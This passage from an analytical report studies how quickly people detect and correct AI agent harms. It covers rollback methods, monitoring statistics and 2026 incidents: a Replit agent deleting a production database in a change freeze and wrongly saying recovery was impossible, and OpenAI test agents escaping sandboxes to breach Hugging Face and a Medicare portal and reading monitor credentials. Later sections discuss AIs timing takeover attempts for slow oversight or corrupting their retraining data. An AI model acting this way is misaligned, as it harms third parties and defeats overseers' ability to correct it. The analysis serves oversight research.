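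Restoring a snapshot cannot undo an effect that has already left the system. *ACRFence* (2026) identifies this as the output commit problem, a classic difficulty in computing. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a rollback that restores a code repository while a message the agent sent remains public.

A system can instead hold back an agent's messages until its work has been checked. *Cordon* (2026) treats the work as a transaction, applying local changes and releasing outgoing effects together only after the whole transaction passes its checks. If the checks fail, the system discards the local changes and sends nothing. Once an effect has gone out, *Cordon* can only record it and, where possible, compensate for it.

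*Atomix* (2026) tested how much difference holding back makes. It interrupted an email-sending workflow for five reasons, such as a failed tool, out-of-date information or a timeout, with 100 trials of each. It then counted how many of these reasons led to an email that should not have been sent.

| Method | Interruptions that let a message out |
|---|---|
| Compensate afterwards | 4 of 5 |
| Return to a checkpoint and repeat | 2 of 5 |
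| Hold the message until the task has passed its checks | None |

Compensation failed because nobody can unsend an email, and returning to a checkpoint failed because the repeated step sent the message again. Every method delivered all of the messages that should have gone out. Two older methods also let no unwanted messages through, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 in *Atomix*.

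Holding a message back only works if the system correctly classifies the message as irreversible. When the experimenters misclassified the effect on purpose, the safeguard never activated and the leak rate was 60%, so the disagreement over 118 tool labels matters in practice. If a company holds every outgoing message for ten minutes, its monitors have at least ten minutes to find a mistake before the message is sent. For an agent that answers urgent calls from a hospital, though, the delay could do harm.

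When holding back an action isn't practical, the agent may have to compensate for its own errors. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for asking a language model to find the compensating step and the information that step needs, because the model may make up either one. An agent that charged the wrong customer could then refund someone else, leaving the company with two errors to correct.

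Few agents seem to have any of these abilities. Of 435 works that *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed, 27 offered some form of rollback. Those 27 include systems that only correct a stored fact, and fewer could reverse a payment or a deletion. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, manuals and other public documents about agents, and found clear evidence of monitoring records in 37 and of recovery in only two. Developers may have recovery methods that they don't describe in public, and the sample was not representative. But if the imbalance is real, many companies are better prepared to find out what an agent did than to reverse it.

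### The Replit deletion

Someone also has to know that recovery is possible. In the Replit case, the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, during a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

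The Stack pointed out that Replit had already documented that rollbacks include database changes. The agent may have lacked this information, or it may have produced an answer that merely sounded plausible. Lemkin had noticed the deletion quickly and the data were still recoverable, so the timing ratio was below 1. But the agent's answer implied that the time to irreversibility had already passed, and a user who believed it would have had no reason to attempt a correction. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it.

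Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by improving rollback and automatically separating development databases from live ones. The separation makes the same deletion less likely. An agent's account of what it can undo is still weak evidence, and a developer can learn more by deleting a test database and trying to restore it.

If Lemkin had believed the agent, recovering the data later could also have meant losing new work, because a Replit rollback discards every change made since the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. If he had spent a week rebuilding the database by hand before discovering that the rollback worked, he would have had to choose between the original data and that week's work.

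## How long do detection and correction take in practice?

An undo command is useful only if somebody notices the mistake while the command still works. A company that can't check everything its AI agents do may have people review a sample. Suppose reviewers look at a random 2% of an agent's actions and recognise half of the bad ones they see. They then catch 1% of the bad actions, so on average the agent takes about 100 bad actions before they catch one. The detection latency is therefore about 100 days if the agent takes one bad action a day, and about one day if it takes 100 a day.

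The actual delay could be much shorter or longer than the average. At one bad action a day, the reviewers have an even chance of catching one within 69 days, but a 5% chance of catching none in 298 days. Whether such a delay is short enough depends on how many bad actions it takes to do unacceptable harm.

| Bad actions needed for unacceptable harm | Chance that reviewers catch an earlier one |
|---|---|
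| 1 | 0% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

These figures assume that reviewers see each sampled action immediately and that finding one failure is enough to stop the agent. Sampling can therefore work well against diffuse failures, but it gives almost no protection against the most concentrated ones.

A recognition rate of one half can mean that reviewers miss half of the bad actions by chance, in which case they will eventually catch every kind of error. It can also mean that they always recognise one kind of error and never recognise another. At one a day, they will then find the first kind after 50 days on average and never find the second. A company can tell the two cases apart by planting errors for its reviewers to find, provided that the planted errors resemble the real ones.

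Reviewers can also find errors sooner if they check the actions that look most suspicious instead of a random sample. Suppose an automatic monitor selects the most suspicious 2%, and these include 20% of all bad actions. The same reviewers then catch one bad action in ten, and the average delay falls from 100 days to 10. An agent that hid its bad actions well could make this selection worse than a random one.

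### Fewer false alarms, longer delays

A company can often notice trouble before anyone confirms an error, for example when a monitor flags more of an agent's actions than usual. Statisticians call this quickest change detection, the problem of recognising as soon as possible that a stream of data has changed while rarely raising false alarms. Page (1954), in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*, proposed what became a standard method, with factory inspection in mind.

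Suppose a monitor flags 1% of an agent's actions in normal operation and 5% once the agent has started to misbehave. Page's method keeps a running score. Each flagged action adds 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5, because flags are five times as likely after the change. Each unflagged action subtracts 0.04, because unflagged actions are slightly less likely after the change (95% against 99%). The score never falls below zero, since otherwise a long run of unflagged actions could hide later misbehavior. An alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 9.21, false alarms are at least 10,000 actions apart on average, because e^9.21 is about 10,000. From a score of zero, six flagged actions reach the threshold if no more than ten unflagged actions come between them.

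Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proved that when false alarms are rare, no method has a much shorter worst-case delay than this one. The delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(A) ÷ s,

where A is the average number of actions between false alarms and s is the average rise in the score per action after the change. In the example, s is 0.05 × 1.61 − 0.95 × 0.041, or about 0.041, which gives a delay of about 223 actions. The table adds weaker signals and a stricter limit on false alarms.

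| Share of actions flagged after the change | Delay with a false alarm every 10,000 actions | Delay with a false alarm every million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 223 actions | 335 actions |
| 3% | 700 actions | 1,050 actions |
| 2% | 2,350 actions | 3,530 actions |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer lengthens the detection delay by only half. If the agent takes 1,000 actions an hour, the company can go from one false alarm every ten hours to one every six weeks, and it will notice misbehaviour after 20 minutes instead of 13. A weak signal lengthens the delay much more. If misbehaviour raises the share of flagged actions only from 1% to 2%, the delay is two to four hours, and if it doesn't raise the share at all, the delay has no limit.

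The method also works only if the change lasts. A single harmful action produces at most one flag, which adds 1.61 to a score that has to reach 9.21. To catch that action, the company would have to respond to every flag, including the false ones raised by one in every hundred normal actions. The trade-off between speed and false alarms is therefore mild for diffuse failures but severe for concentrated ones.

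### Response times in experiments

Automatic systems can respond within seconds when developers have specified what to look for. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested a system that checks an agent's work after each step. A developer writes a rule that names a tool, a harmful condition (such as a copy of a sensitive file in an unprotected folder) and a remedy (delete the copy). Whenever the agent uses that tool, it checks whether the condition holds. If so, it carries out the remedy, abandons its task and writes a second rule to block similar plans in future. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.

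| Type of agent | Check | Response | Writing the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 6.9 seconds | 10.5 seconds | 49.3 seconds |
| Does household tasks in a simulation | 8.6 seconds | 22.2 seconds | 94.0 seconds |
| Uses a web browser | 11.7 seconds | 25.9 seconds | 36.3 seconds |

Detection and correction together took between 17 and 38 seconds. Creating the new rule took longer, but the rule protects only later tasks. In the household simulation, the agents restored a safe state in 134 of 143 incidents. Speed did not help with every kind of harm, because the check happens only after the agent has acted. Xiao and colleagues class 18 of the 25 kinds of risky coding task as irreversible, including posting sensitive files online. The 18 also include faulty code, which somebody could presumably rewrite, so the count may be too high.

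They wrote the rules from the test sets' own descriptions of the risks, so the results apply to harms that someone has foreseen. With these rules, the coding agent detected 542 of 567 incidents, or 96%. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, it detected 85%. The checks lengthened the average harmless household task from 27 to 40 seconds and the average harmless browser task from 65 to 91. They raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, though the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35.

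Xiao and colleagues caution against comparing their times with the usual figures in computer security, which describe whole breaches and often run to days or months. They start timing when a rule triggers a check, so they record no time for a harm that no rule covers.

*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) measured the warning before a harm in steps instead of seconds. It studied teams of AI agents under an attack that takes effect only after the team has finished its work. The 2,082 recorded runs averaged 14 steps. A detector that read each run as it unfolded flagged 99.5% of the 428 successful attacks, with a median of 12 steps left. It raised a false alarm on about 1% of the runs that contained no trace of an attack.

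If each step took ten seconds, 12 steps would leave two minutes, which is enough time for an automatic stop but probably not for an engineer on call. The warning is also useful only if a trusted part of the system can block the next stage. A false-alarm rate of 1% may be too high for an automatic stop. If one run in 10,000 were under attack, the system would stop about 100 harmless runs for every real attack. The 12 steps are not a general estimate, because Fernandez Arias and colleagues found that the detector depended partly on conspicuous features of this attack and reacted later without them.

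### The Hugging Face breach

Incidents outside the laboratory took far longer to detect and correct. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The agents gained access to the internet, which the test environment should have prevented. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their test tasks. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

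OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first disclosure of internal settings from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 UTC on Saturday, 11 July. The agents downloaded the private code about 44 hours later, at 00:50 on Monday. Hugging Face cut off their network access the same day, and their last recorded action was at 14:14, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The response therefore took up to 58 hours, giving an estimated timing ratio (response time divided by time until the download) between 1 and 1.3. A response 14 hours faster would have prevented the download.

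Other harms from the same breach had lower ratios. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected servers and found no sign of tampering with its public models. The agents gained the ability to change some of the company's code, but noze reports that a review found no unauthorised changes.

According to noze, several security tools at Hugging Face produced signals during the attack, but nobody combined them or raised their priority in time. Part of the attack also took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

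The investigators used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models they tried first blocked their requests because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators then switched to a model they ran on their own servers. A company can avoid this delay by choosing and testing such a model before an incident.

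OpenAI had also received warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a security test, but on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. They took the server offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

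The June alert came two weeks before the breach, but it does not count as detection under the timing ratio's definition because nobody who could respond recognised what it meant. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems also shows how much harm can occur between an alert and the response. On 19 July, a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that same tool. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. To protect the secrets, they would have had to act within two hours and 40 minutes. OpenAI could replace the credentials, but only after the agents had had a chance to use them.

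When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did not yet know that its own agents had carried out the attack. It was asking, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Identifying the source took nine days from the start of the breach, a week longer than Hugging Face needed to contain it. The attack had ended by then, but until someone identified the source, nobody could be sure that it would not start again.

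METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research also examined the incident. OpenAI asked them to consider only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore doesn't cover the June alert or the response on 19 and 20 July. The evidence for those comes mainly from OpenAI, although outside advisers helped to check its key findings.

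### The Medicare portal

A smaller breach took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), though it was already the morning of 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages the government released to parliament in November.

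| Stage | Date in Australia | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | At most 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | About 36 hours |
| They confirm the weakness | 15 September | 4 days |

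Detection time depends on who has to respond. OpenAI could restrict its own agents as soon as it learned of the problem, which took at most 54 days. Only the agency could repair the portal, and its staff learned of the problem after 84 days, at least 29 days after OpenAI did. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the incident until nine days later.

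OpenAI wrote that its agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. Albanese described the hack as minor, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Reading the files was irreversible but did little harm.

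The open weakness was potentially more serious, because someone else could have found it during those 88 days. HeadTopics reports that Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between discovering a weakness and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If an attacker had discovered this weakness on the morning OpenAI sent its email and exploited it 10 hours later, the attack would have come more than a day before the agency's staff read the message. There is no indication that this happened.

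The following table compares the three cases. All dates are in 2026.

| Stage | Hugging Face | OpenAI's own systems | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 11–13 July | 19 July | 18 June |
| Detection | By 13 July, at Hugging Face | 19 July | By 12 August at OpenAI, 11 September at the agency |
| Attribution to OpenAI's agents | 20 July | 19 July | By 12 August |
| Containment | 13 July at Hugging Face, 20–29 July at OpenAI | From 19 July | In progress by 14 September |
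| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | By 7 August | By 24 September |
| Reversible | Stolen credentials, control of servers | Agents' accounts and changes, exposed credentials | The weakness in the portal |
| Irreversible | Copying of private code and data | Reading of 956 secrets | Reading of non-public files |

The last containment date for Hugging Face refers to OpenAI's models, not to the break-in. OpenAI reported that all versions of the model mainly responsible had been shut down by 23 July, but it then found another and shut it down on 29 July. The disclosure date for the Medicare portal comes from *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), which reported the government's announcement.

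Three cases are too few to establish a typical response time, and all of them involve OpenAI's agents during training or testing, with some of its customer safeguards switched off. In these cases, detection was not always the slowest step. Tools at Hugging Face and OpenAI had raised alerts long before anyone acted on them, and in the Medicare case more than a month passed between OpenAI's discovery and the agency's confirmation.

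### Failures missing from the record

Any list of known incidents leaves out the failures that nobody has detected, and so makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose ten failures occur on 1 June, and people detect five after 10 days and the other five after 300. A list compiled in December will include only the first five and give an average latency of 10 days, when the true average is 155. If people never detect some of the failures, even a list compiled years later will underestimate the time to detection.

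The Medicare breach would be missing too if OpenAI had not searched its old records. OpenAI (2026) reported on 28 July that its review after the Hugging Face attack had found a small number of other accounts that its agents had used without permission. By 12 August, a search of billions of past training and test runs had also found the Medicare incident. Such a search can find only what its designers thought to look for, and only if the company has kept the records.

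Public disclosure dates cannot substitute for detection dates. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models broke into real systems during tests, Axios reports. Anthropic's announcement on 30 July concerned three organisations and tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest tests took place three to four months before the announcement, so Anthropic took at most that long to detect the first breach and may have detected it much sooner. In the Medicare case, using the public announcement as the detection date would overstate OpenAI's detection time by about six weeks.

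### What the inquiries have added

Inquiries in Australia since October have revealed more about delays in reporting. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, apologised at a parliamentary hearing, according to *OpenAI przeprasza* by the Polish broadcaster TVN24. He said staff had treated the Medicare breach as a technical problem and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, an approach he now considered inadequate. OpenAI has since begun monitoring its tests in real time, with an alarm for forbidden uses of the internet.

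Kwon credited these changes with a faster response to another breach, which involved the government of New South Wales. OpenAI notified that government within 48 hours. It is unclear from the report whether the 48 hours began with the breach or with its discovery. If they began with the discovery, the figure shows that OpenAI now passes on information faster, but not that it detects breaches faster.

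Kwon said OpenAI will also notify victims before it fully understands an incident. This should shorten the delay but will probably produce more false or incomplete warnings, which recipients have to check. Services Australia took four days to confirm a correct warning.

At the same hearing, Dave Orr, who is responsible for safeguards at Anthropic, said the company had searched hundreds of millions of records for similar break-ins to Australian government services and found none. This is some evidence that Anthropic's agents rarely do this, though how strong it is depends on how reliably the search would have recognised such a break-in.

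In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare incident. They include a duty to report harm caused by AI within a fixed time, but the government has not yet said how long companies will have, according to HeadTopics. Until such a law takes effect, companies can decide whether to disclose these incidents, as the Czech magazine Computertrends points out in *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. If companies had been required to report within 48 hours of discovery, Services Australia would have been warned at least 27 days earlier, but OpenAI would still have taken up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done.

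## When is a sharp line still the better model?

The response times in the previous section range from seconds to months, which suits a scale better than two categories. But four arguments support keeping a sharp line between low and high stakes: some errors are immediately irreversible, an AI system may choose when to act, some harms weaken people's ability to correct them, and people may learn of a deadline only after it has passed.

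### Errors beyond repair

Learning theory has a similar line, between errors a learner can make up for and errors it can't. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of an agent's two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. If it tries one to find out, it may never get a second chance. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes the same point with two environments that differ only in which action is fatal. Any algorithm's losses will keep growing in proportion to time in at least one of them.

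Most guarantees in learning theory rule out or ignore traps, which are states that do permanent damage to the agent's results. Some return the agent to its starting point at regular intervals, and others assume that it can always reach any state from any other. A third approach judges the agent only by how well it does from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, since no action there is better than any other. Kosoy adds that algorithms with guarantees of this kind for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

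Plaut and colleagues give their agent a mentor it can ask before acting. At each step, an ordinary learning method proposes an action. The agent takes that action if the mentor has taken the same one in a similar situation. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor does. It also asks at random now and then, which improves the learning method's proposals.

This works only if advice carries over between similar situations. For example, what a doctor would do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also right for a 3.1 mm spot. Formally, let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding a catastrophe after action a in situation s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. For any two situations s and s′, Plaut and colleagues assume that

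|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′),

where L is a constant. Following advice from a situation at a distance of 0.001 therefore adds at most 0.001L to the risk. The agent must be able to measure these distances perfectly, and the mentor's choices must follow a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect. Regret here means the agent's shortfall against the mentor, so an agent that follows its mentor into Hell has no regret.

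Under these assumptions, the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The exponent is below 1, so both shrink as a share of T and the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient. The exponent is 3/4 if only the size of the spot matters (n = 1) and 21/22 if ten features matter (n = 10). The table ignores constants and logarithms.

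| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | Bound as a share of a million decisions | Decisions until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10²² |

An agent that makes 1,000 decisions an hour would need more than a quadrillion years to make 10²² decisions, and most real tasks have more than ten relevant features. The difficulty is that the mentor has to cover so many situations. If advice is good up to a distance of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten questions cover one dimension, but ten dimensions need about ten billion. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, though starting with a set of examples could greatly reduce the number of questions. They also note that Ortner and Ryabko reached a bound with the same exponent in 2012 for agents whose errors are all recoverable. The slow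 learning therefore seems to come from the number of dimensions, not from irreversibility.

Low regret does not rule out a catastrophe either. The proof first bounds the agent's extra risk of irreparable damage, then allows for the possibility that such damage could eliminate all later reward. In the first row of the table, a regret of 3% could mean a 3% chance of losing everything.

Kosoy had already proved a similar result for a simpler world, with a finite number of states and of hypotheses about how the world works. Her agent can hand a decision to an advisor, who must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability. The agent acts alone only if, under every hypothesis it still considers plausible, the advisor might have taken the same action. It can end up doing better than the advisor, whereas Plaut and colleagues only show that their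 agent does nearly as well as its mentor. Over a million decisions, ignoring constants, Kosoy's regret bound is about 32,000, the same as in the first row of the table, but her agent hands over only about 32 decisions, while Plaut and colleagues' agent may ask 32,000 questions. The constants are large, however, and one of them is the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, which multiplies both of Kosoy's figures by 1,000 if there are 100 hypotheses.

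Her bound also depends on how much reward an agent can lose through a non-fatal error, which varies continuously. A trap is the limiting case, in which the loss keeps growing for as long as the deployment lasts. Suppose Hell had an exit that led to Heaven after m decisions, and the deployment lasted 1,000 decisions. An agent that chose wrongly would lose about 1% of its reward if m were 10, 10% if m were 100, and everything if m were 1,000. A state that takes 1,000 years to leave is not a trap in Kosoy's sense, because the loss eventually stops growing, but in a five-year deployment it has practically the same effect.

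Errors that are immediately irreparable therefore sit at the end of the continuous scale and don't refute it. They still need their own method, because when the time to irreversibility is zero, as with failures too fast for active protection, the check has to come before the act. Both proofs also assume that the agent follows the procedure and asks when it should, so they cover an agent that doesn't know which action is fatal but not one that knows and hides it.

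### When the system chooses its moment

An agent that hides its intentions could also choose when to act, so the time to harm would depend on the time to detection. Suppose a harm becomes irreversible after two hours in half of all cases and after 20 hours in the other half, and people need one hour to respond in half of all cases and ten hours in the other half. The average response time is 5.5 hours and the average deadline is 11 hours, a ratio of 0.5. But with these same averages, people could correct every harm in time if the slow responses all coincided with the long deadlines, and only half if they all coincided with the short ones.

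| How the two times are related | Corrected in time |
|---|---|
| Fast harms always meet fast responses | 100% |
| The times are unrelated | 75% |
| Fast harms always meet slow responses | 50% |

The averages are the same in all three rows. An AI system would produce the last row if it could tell when people were slow to respond and saved its fastest harms for those times. If it caused harm only then, nobody would ever correct a harm in time. A developer who had measured response times only on ordinary mistakes would have no sign of this.

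The two times can also be related without anyone intending it. Carlsmith (2024) gives the example of a war or natural disaster in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*. Such an event could make it worthwhile for many AI agents to seek power at once, even if they never communicate. He quotes Christiano's earlier argument that an unrecoverable catastrophe would probably come in such a period, when a local shock pushes more and more automated systems outside the conditions they were trained for. The same shock would keep the people who have to respond busy elsewhere.

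A developer can allow for this by dividing the slowest response time by the shortest deadline, which in the example gives 10/2, or 5. To bring this ratio below 1, the developer has to cut the slowest response to under two hours or keep every harm reversible for more than ten hours. The developer can also make response times unpredictable, for instance by varying who is on duty and when. If the system cannot tell when people are slow, the share corrected in time returns to 75%, or stays at 50% if the system always picks the fast harm.

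An AI system that chooses when to act can also turn a gradual change into a sudden one. A commenter on Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes a system whose chance of taking over the world rises by one percentage point a day, and that acts only once it estimates that chance at 23%. For 22 days, people see nothing wrong. The company might run tests that make the system overestimate its chances by five points, so it acts on day 18, when an attempt would fail 82% of the time. But if the system waits for 99%, the same tests would provoke an attempt with a 94% chance of success. The commenter admits that nobody knows the threshold, or whether an AI system would decide this way.

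Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objects that the model treats AI as a single entity that cares only about taking over. With many copies from several companies, he expects some to be caught even if each one calculates correctly. If 200 copies each had an independent 1% chance of giving themselves away early, people would have an 87% chance of noticing at least one. But copies that apply the same rule to the same information are not independent, so they might all wait.

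This argument counts against using average latencies, but developers can still compare the two times if they use the worst case. A developer who cannot limit the slowest response time, or the information the system has about it, has no worst case to use and should treat the setting as high-stakes.

### Harms that make correction harder

The response time can also depend on the harm itself, whereas so far it has varied only with the moment. Christiano's definition of low stakes requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt their training quickly or to seize control of resources from people. The word "quickly" makes the first part of this condition a comparison of times too. Suppose a system could spoil the data for its own retraining in ten days. If its developers retrain it every three days, the ratio is 0.3 and they correct its behaviour before it spoils the data. If they retrain it every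 20 days, they use spoiled data, and every later correction relies on the same data. After that, no other harm that takes retraining to correct has a reliable correction time, however low its ratio was before.

Two of the incidents described earlier had milder versions of this problem. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also deleted the backups, and OpenAI's agents read the credentials for the security tool that had flagged them.

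A harm that steadily slows the response can produce a sharp line even though every quantity involved changes smoothly. Suppose reviewers need ten days of work at full strength to find and fix a fault, but the fault also damages the records they work from, so their effectiveness falls at a constant rate r per day. By day t they have done (1 − e^(−rt))/r days' worth of work. This total stays below 1/r however long they continue, so they never finish if r is 10% or more.

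| Daily loss of effectiveness | Time to find and fix the fault |
|---|---|
| None | 10 days |
| 2% | 11 days |
| 5% | 14 days |
| 8% | 20 days |
| 9.5% | 32 days |
| 10% or more | Never |

If the harm becomes irreversible after 15 days, a developer who measured response time before the fault would calculate a ratio of 10/15, or 0.67, in every row. The true ratio is 0.92 at a loss of 5% a day and 1.3 at 8%, and it has no upper limit at 10%. Another commenter on Barak's review expects a continuous process to produce a similar break in AI takeover. The commenter compares this to exponential growth, where a quantity dies out if each step multiplies it by slightly less than one and grows without limit if the factor is slightly more than one.

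Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many of the most consequential failures in current AI systems weaken correction in this way. People who keep getting good results from an AI system check it less and less, and serious errors may be too rare to make them careful again. Reviewers may sign off on every decision without having the time, evidence or authority to reject one. An agent can store false information in its memory and treat it as established fact in a later session. Kasneci and Kasneci think the most serious outcome may be a society that gradually loses its ability to notice, dispute and correct mistakes, which would also make gradual disempowerment harder to stop.

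Their paper is a perspective piece with no new data, and it does not estimate how common these failures are. It suggests measures including the mean time to detection and recovery, how often staff report near misses, and the share of seriously wrong outputs that people correct before anyone acts on them.

The mean time to detection leaves out errors that nobody finds, so it can fall as detection gets worse. If reviewers take two days to find easy errors and 20 to find hard ones, and then stop finding the hard ones, the mean drops to two days. Kasneci and Kasneci also propose recording how many planted errors reviewers find, which would show that detection had worsened if some of the planted errors were hard to find.

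The continuous view has to change because a timing ratio based on response times from before the harm can be badly wrong, and beyond a certain point more time doesn't help. Where that point lies still depends on quantities that developers can change. If the reviewers in the example kept a copy of their records that the fault could not reach, their effectiveness would not fall and they would finish in ten days. But near that point, a small error in estimating r can mean that a correction expected to come late never comes at all, so a developer would do better to set a firm limit well below it than to rely on an exact ratio.

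### An unknown deadline

People may also be unable to calculate a ratio because they don't know when the harm becomes irreversible. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that this is a large part of why aligning a very powerful AI system is so hard. Its developers must succeed on the "first critical try" because a failure would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve the problem within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries.

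Carlsmith agrees that people won't necessarily know when the critical try is happening, but he questions how much follows from this. Taking a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water could be poisoned, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get difficult things, such as the Moon landing, right the first time by learning from similar situations with lower stakes. Whether AI developers can do this depends on whether their lower-stakes situations are similar enough.

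In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can safely test an AI system only before it is able to kill everyone, but its good behaviour has to continue after it becomes able to. They compare this to testing a colleague, Bob, as a future dictator by making him the mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could try to trick a weaker system into believing it had real power, but a system they can fool differs from one they can't. They could also try to predict a system's behaviour from a theory of how its mind works, but they could not test that theory under the conditions that matter.

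Yudkowsky and Soares add that a theory can pass thousands of tests and still fail in new conditions. Newton's laws were extremely successful but would be wrong for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only early hints of this failure were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

Barak calls this view too "binary". He expects AI systems to improve continuously and at different rates in different skills, while people use AI to strengthen their defences. In his version of the analogy, many generations of Bobs start as interns, then manage teams, and might later run a town and then a province. He finds it unlikely that all of them would hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He expects a series of increasingly large failures long before one that could kill everyone. If people still fail, he thinks it will be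 because they missed every one of their many chances. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* similarly proposes that developers of early human-level AI systems make it a top priority to build and test safeguards that let them catch and fix a misaligned model even if they haven't solved alignment.

One commenter replies to Barak that a gradual path still leaves a gap between failures people can observe and learn from and failures that kill the observers. Lessons from the first kind have to carry over to the second. Another commenter says the gap could be wide if AI systems can reliably hide their aims at a much lower level of ability than they need to take over. Researchers could then study such systems only below the lower level, but would need methods that work at the higher one. Barak answers that research on current systems can still be useful, though it may show that the problems get worse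 as systems grow.

The incidents of 2026 support Barak's expectation that smaller failures come first. OpenAI had three warnings in the six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but it resumed the tests after the third. Barak concedes that people might explain such failures away. The incidents also provide little evidence for or against Yudkowsky and Soares's main claim, since nothing suggests that these agents could have taken over the world. According to a review in Lawfare, their book leaves three questions open, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI system.

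Carlsmith says in a footnote that the ability to take over is a matter of probability, so there may be a succession of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last, rather than a single critical try. Suppose ten systems each make one attempt, with chances of success of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%. People then have a 57% chance of surviving all ten. If they could learn from the first five failed attempts how to prevent the rest, their overall chance of survival would rise to 86%. Learning from failed attempts is therefore valuable, but each attempt might succeed, and people can't learn this way if the systems wait until they are almost sure to succeed.

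Carlsmith also considers AI agents that seek power independently, and points out that people are safer if the attempts are spread over a longer period. Suppose it takes 30 days to contain one such agent. If the next appears six months after the first, people will have been back in control for about five months. If it appears after three days, they have to deal with both at once.

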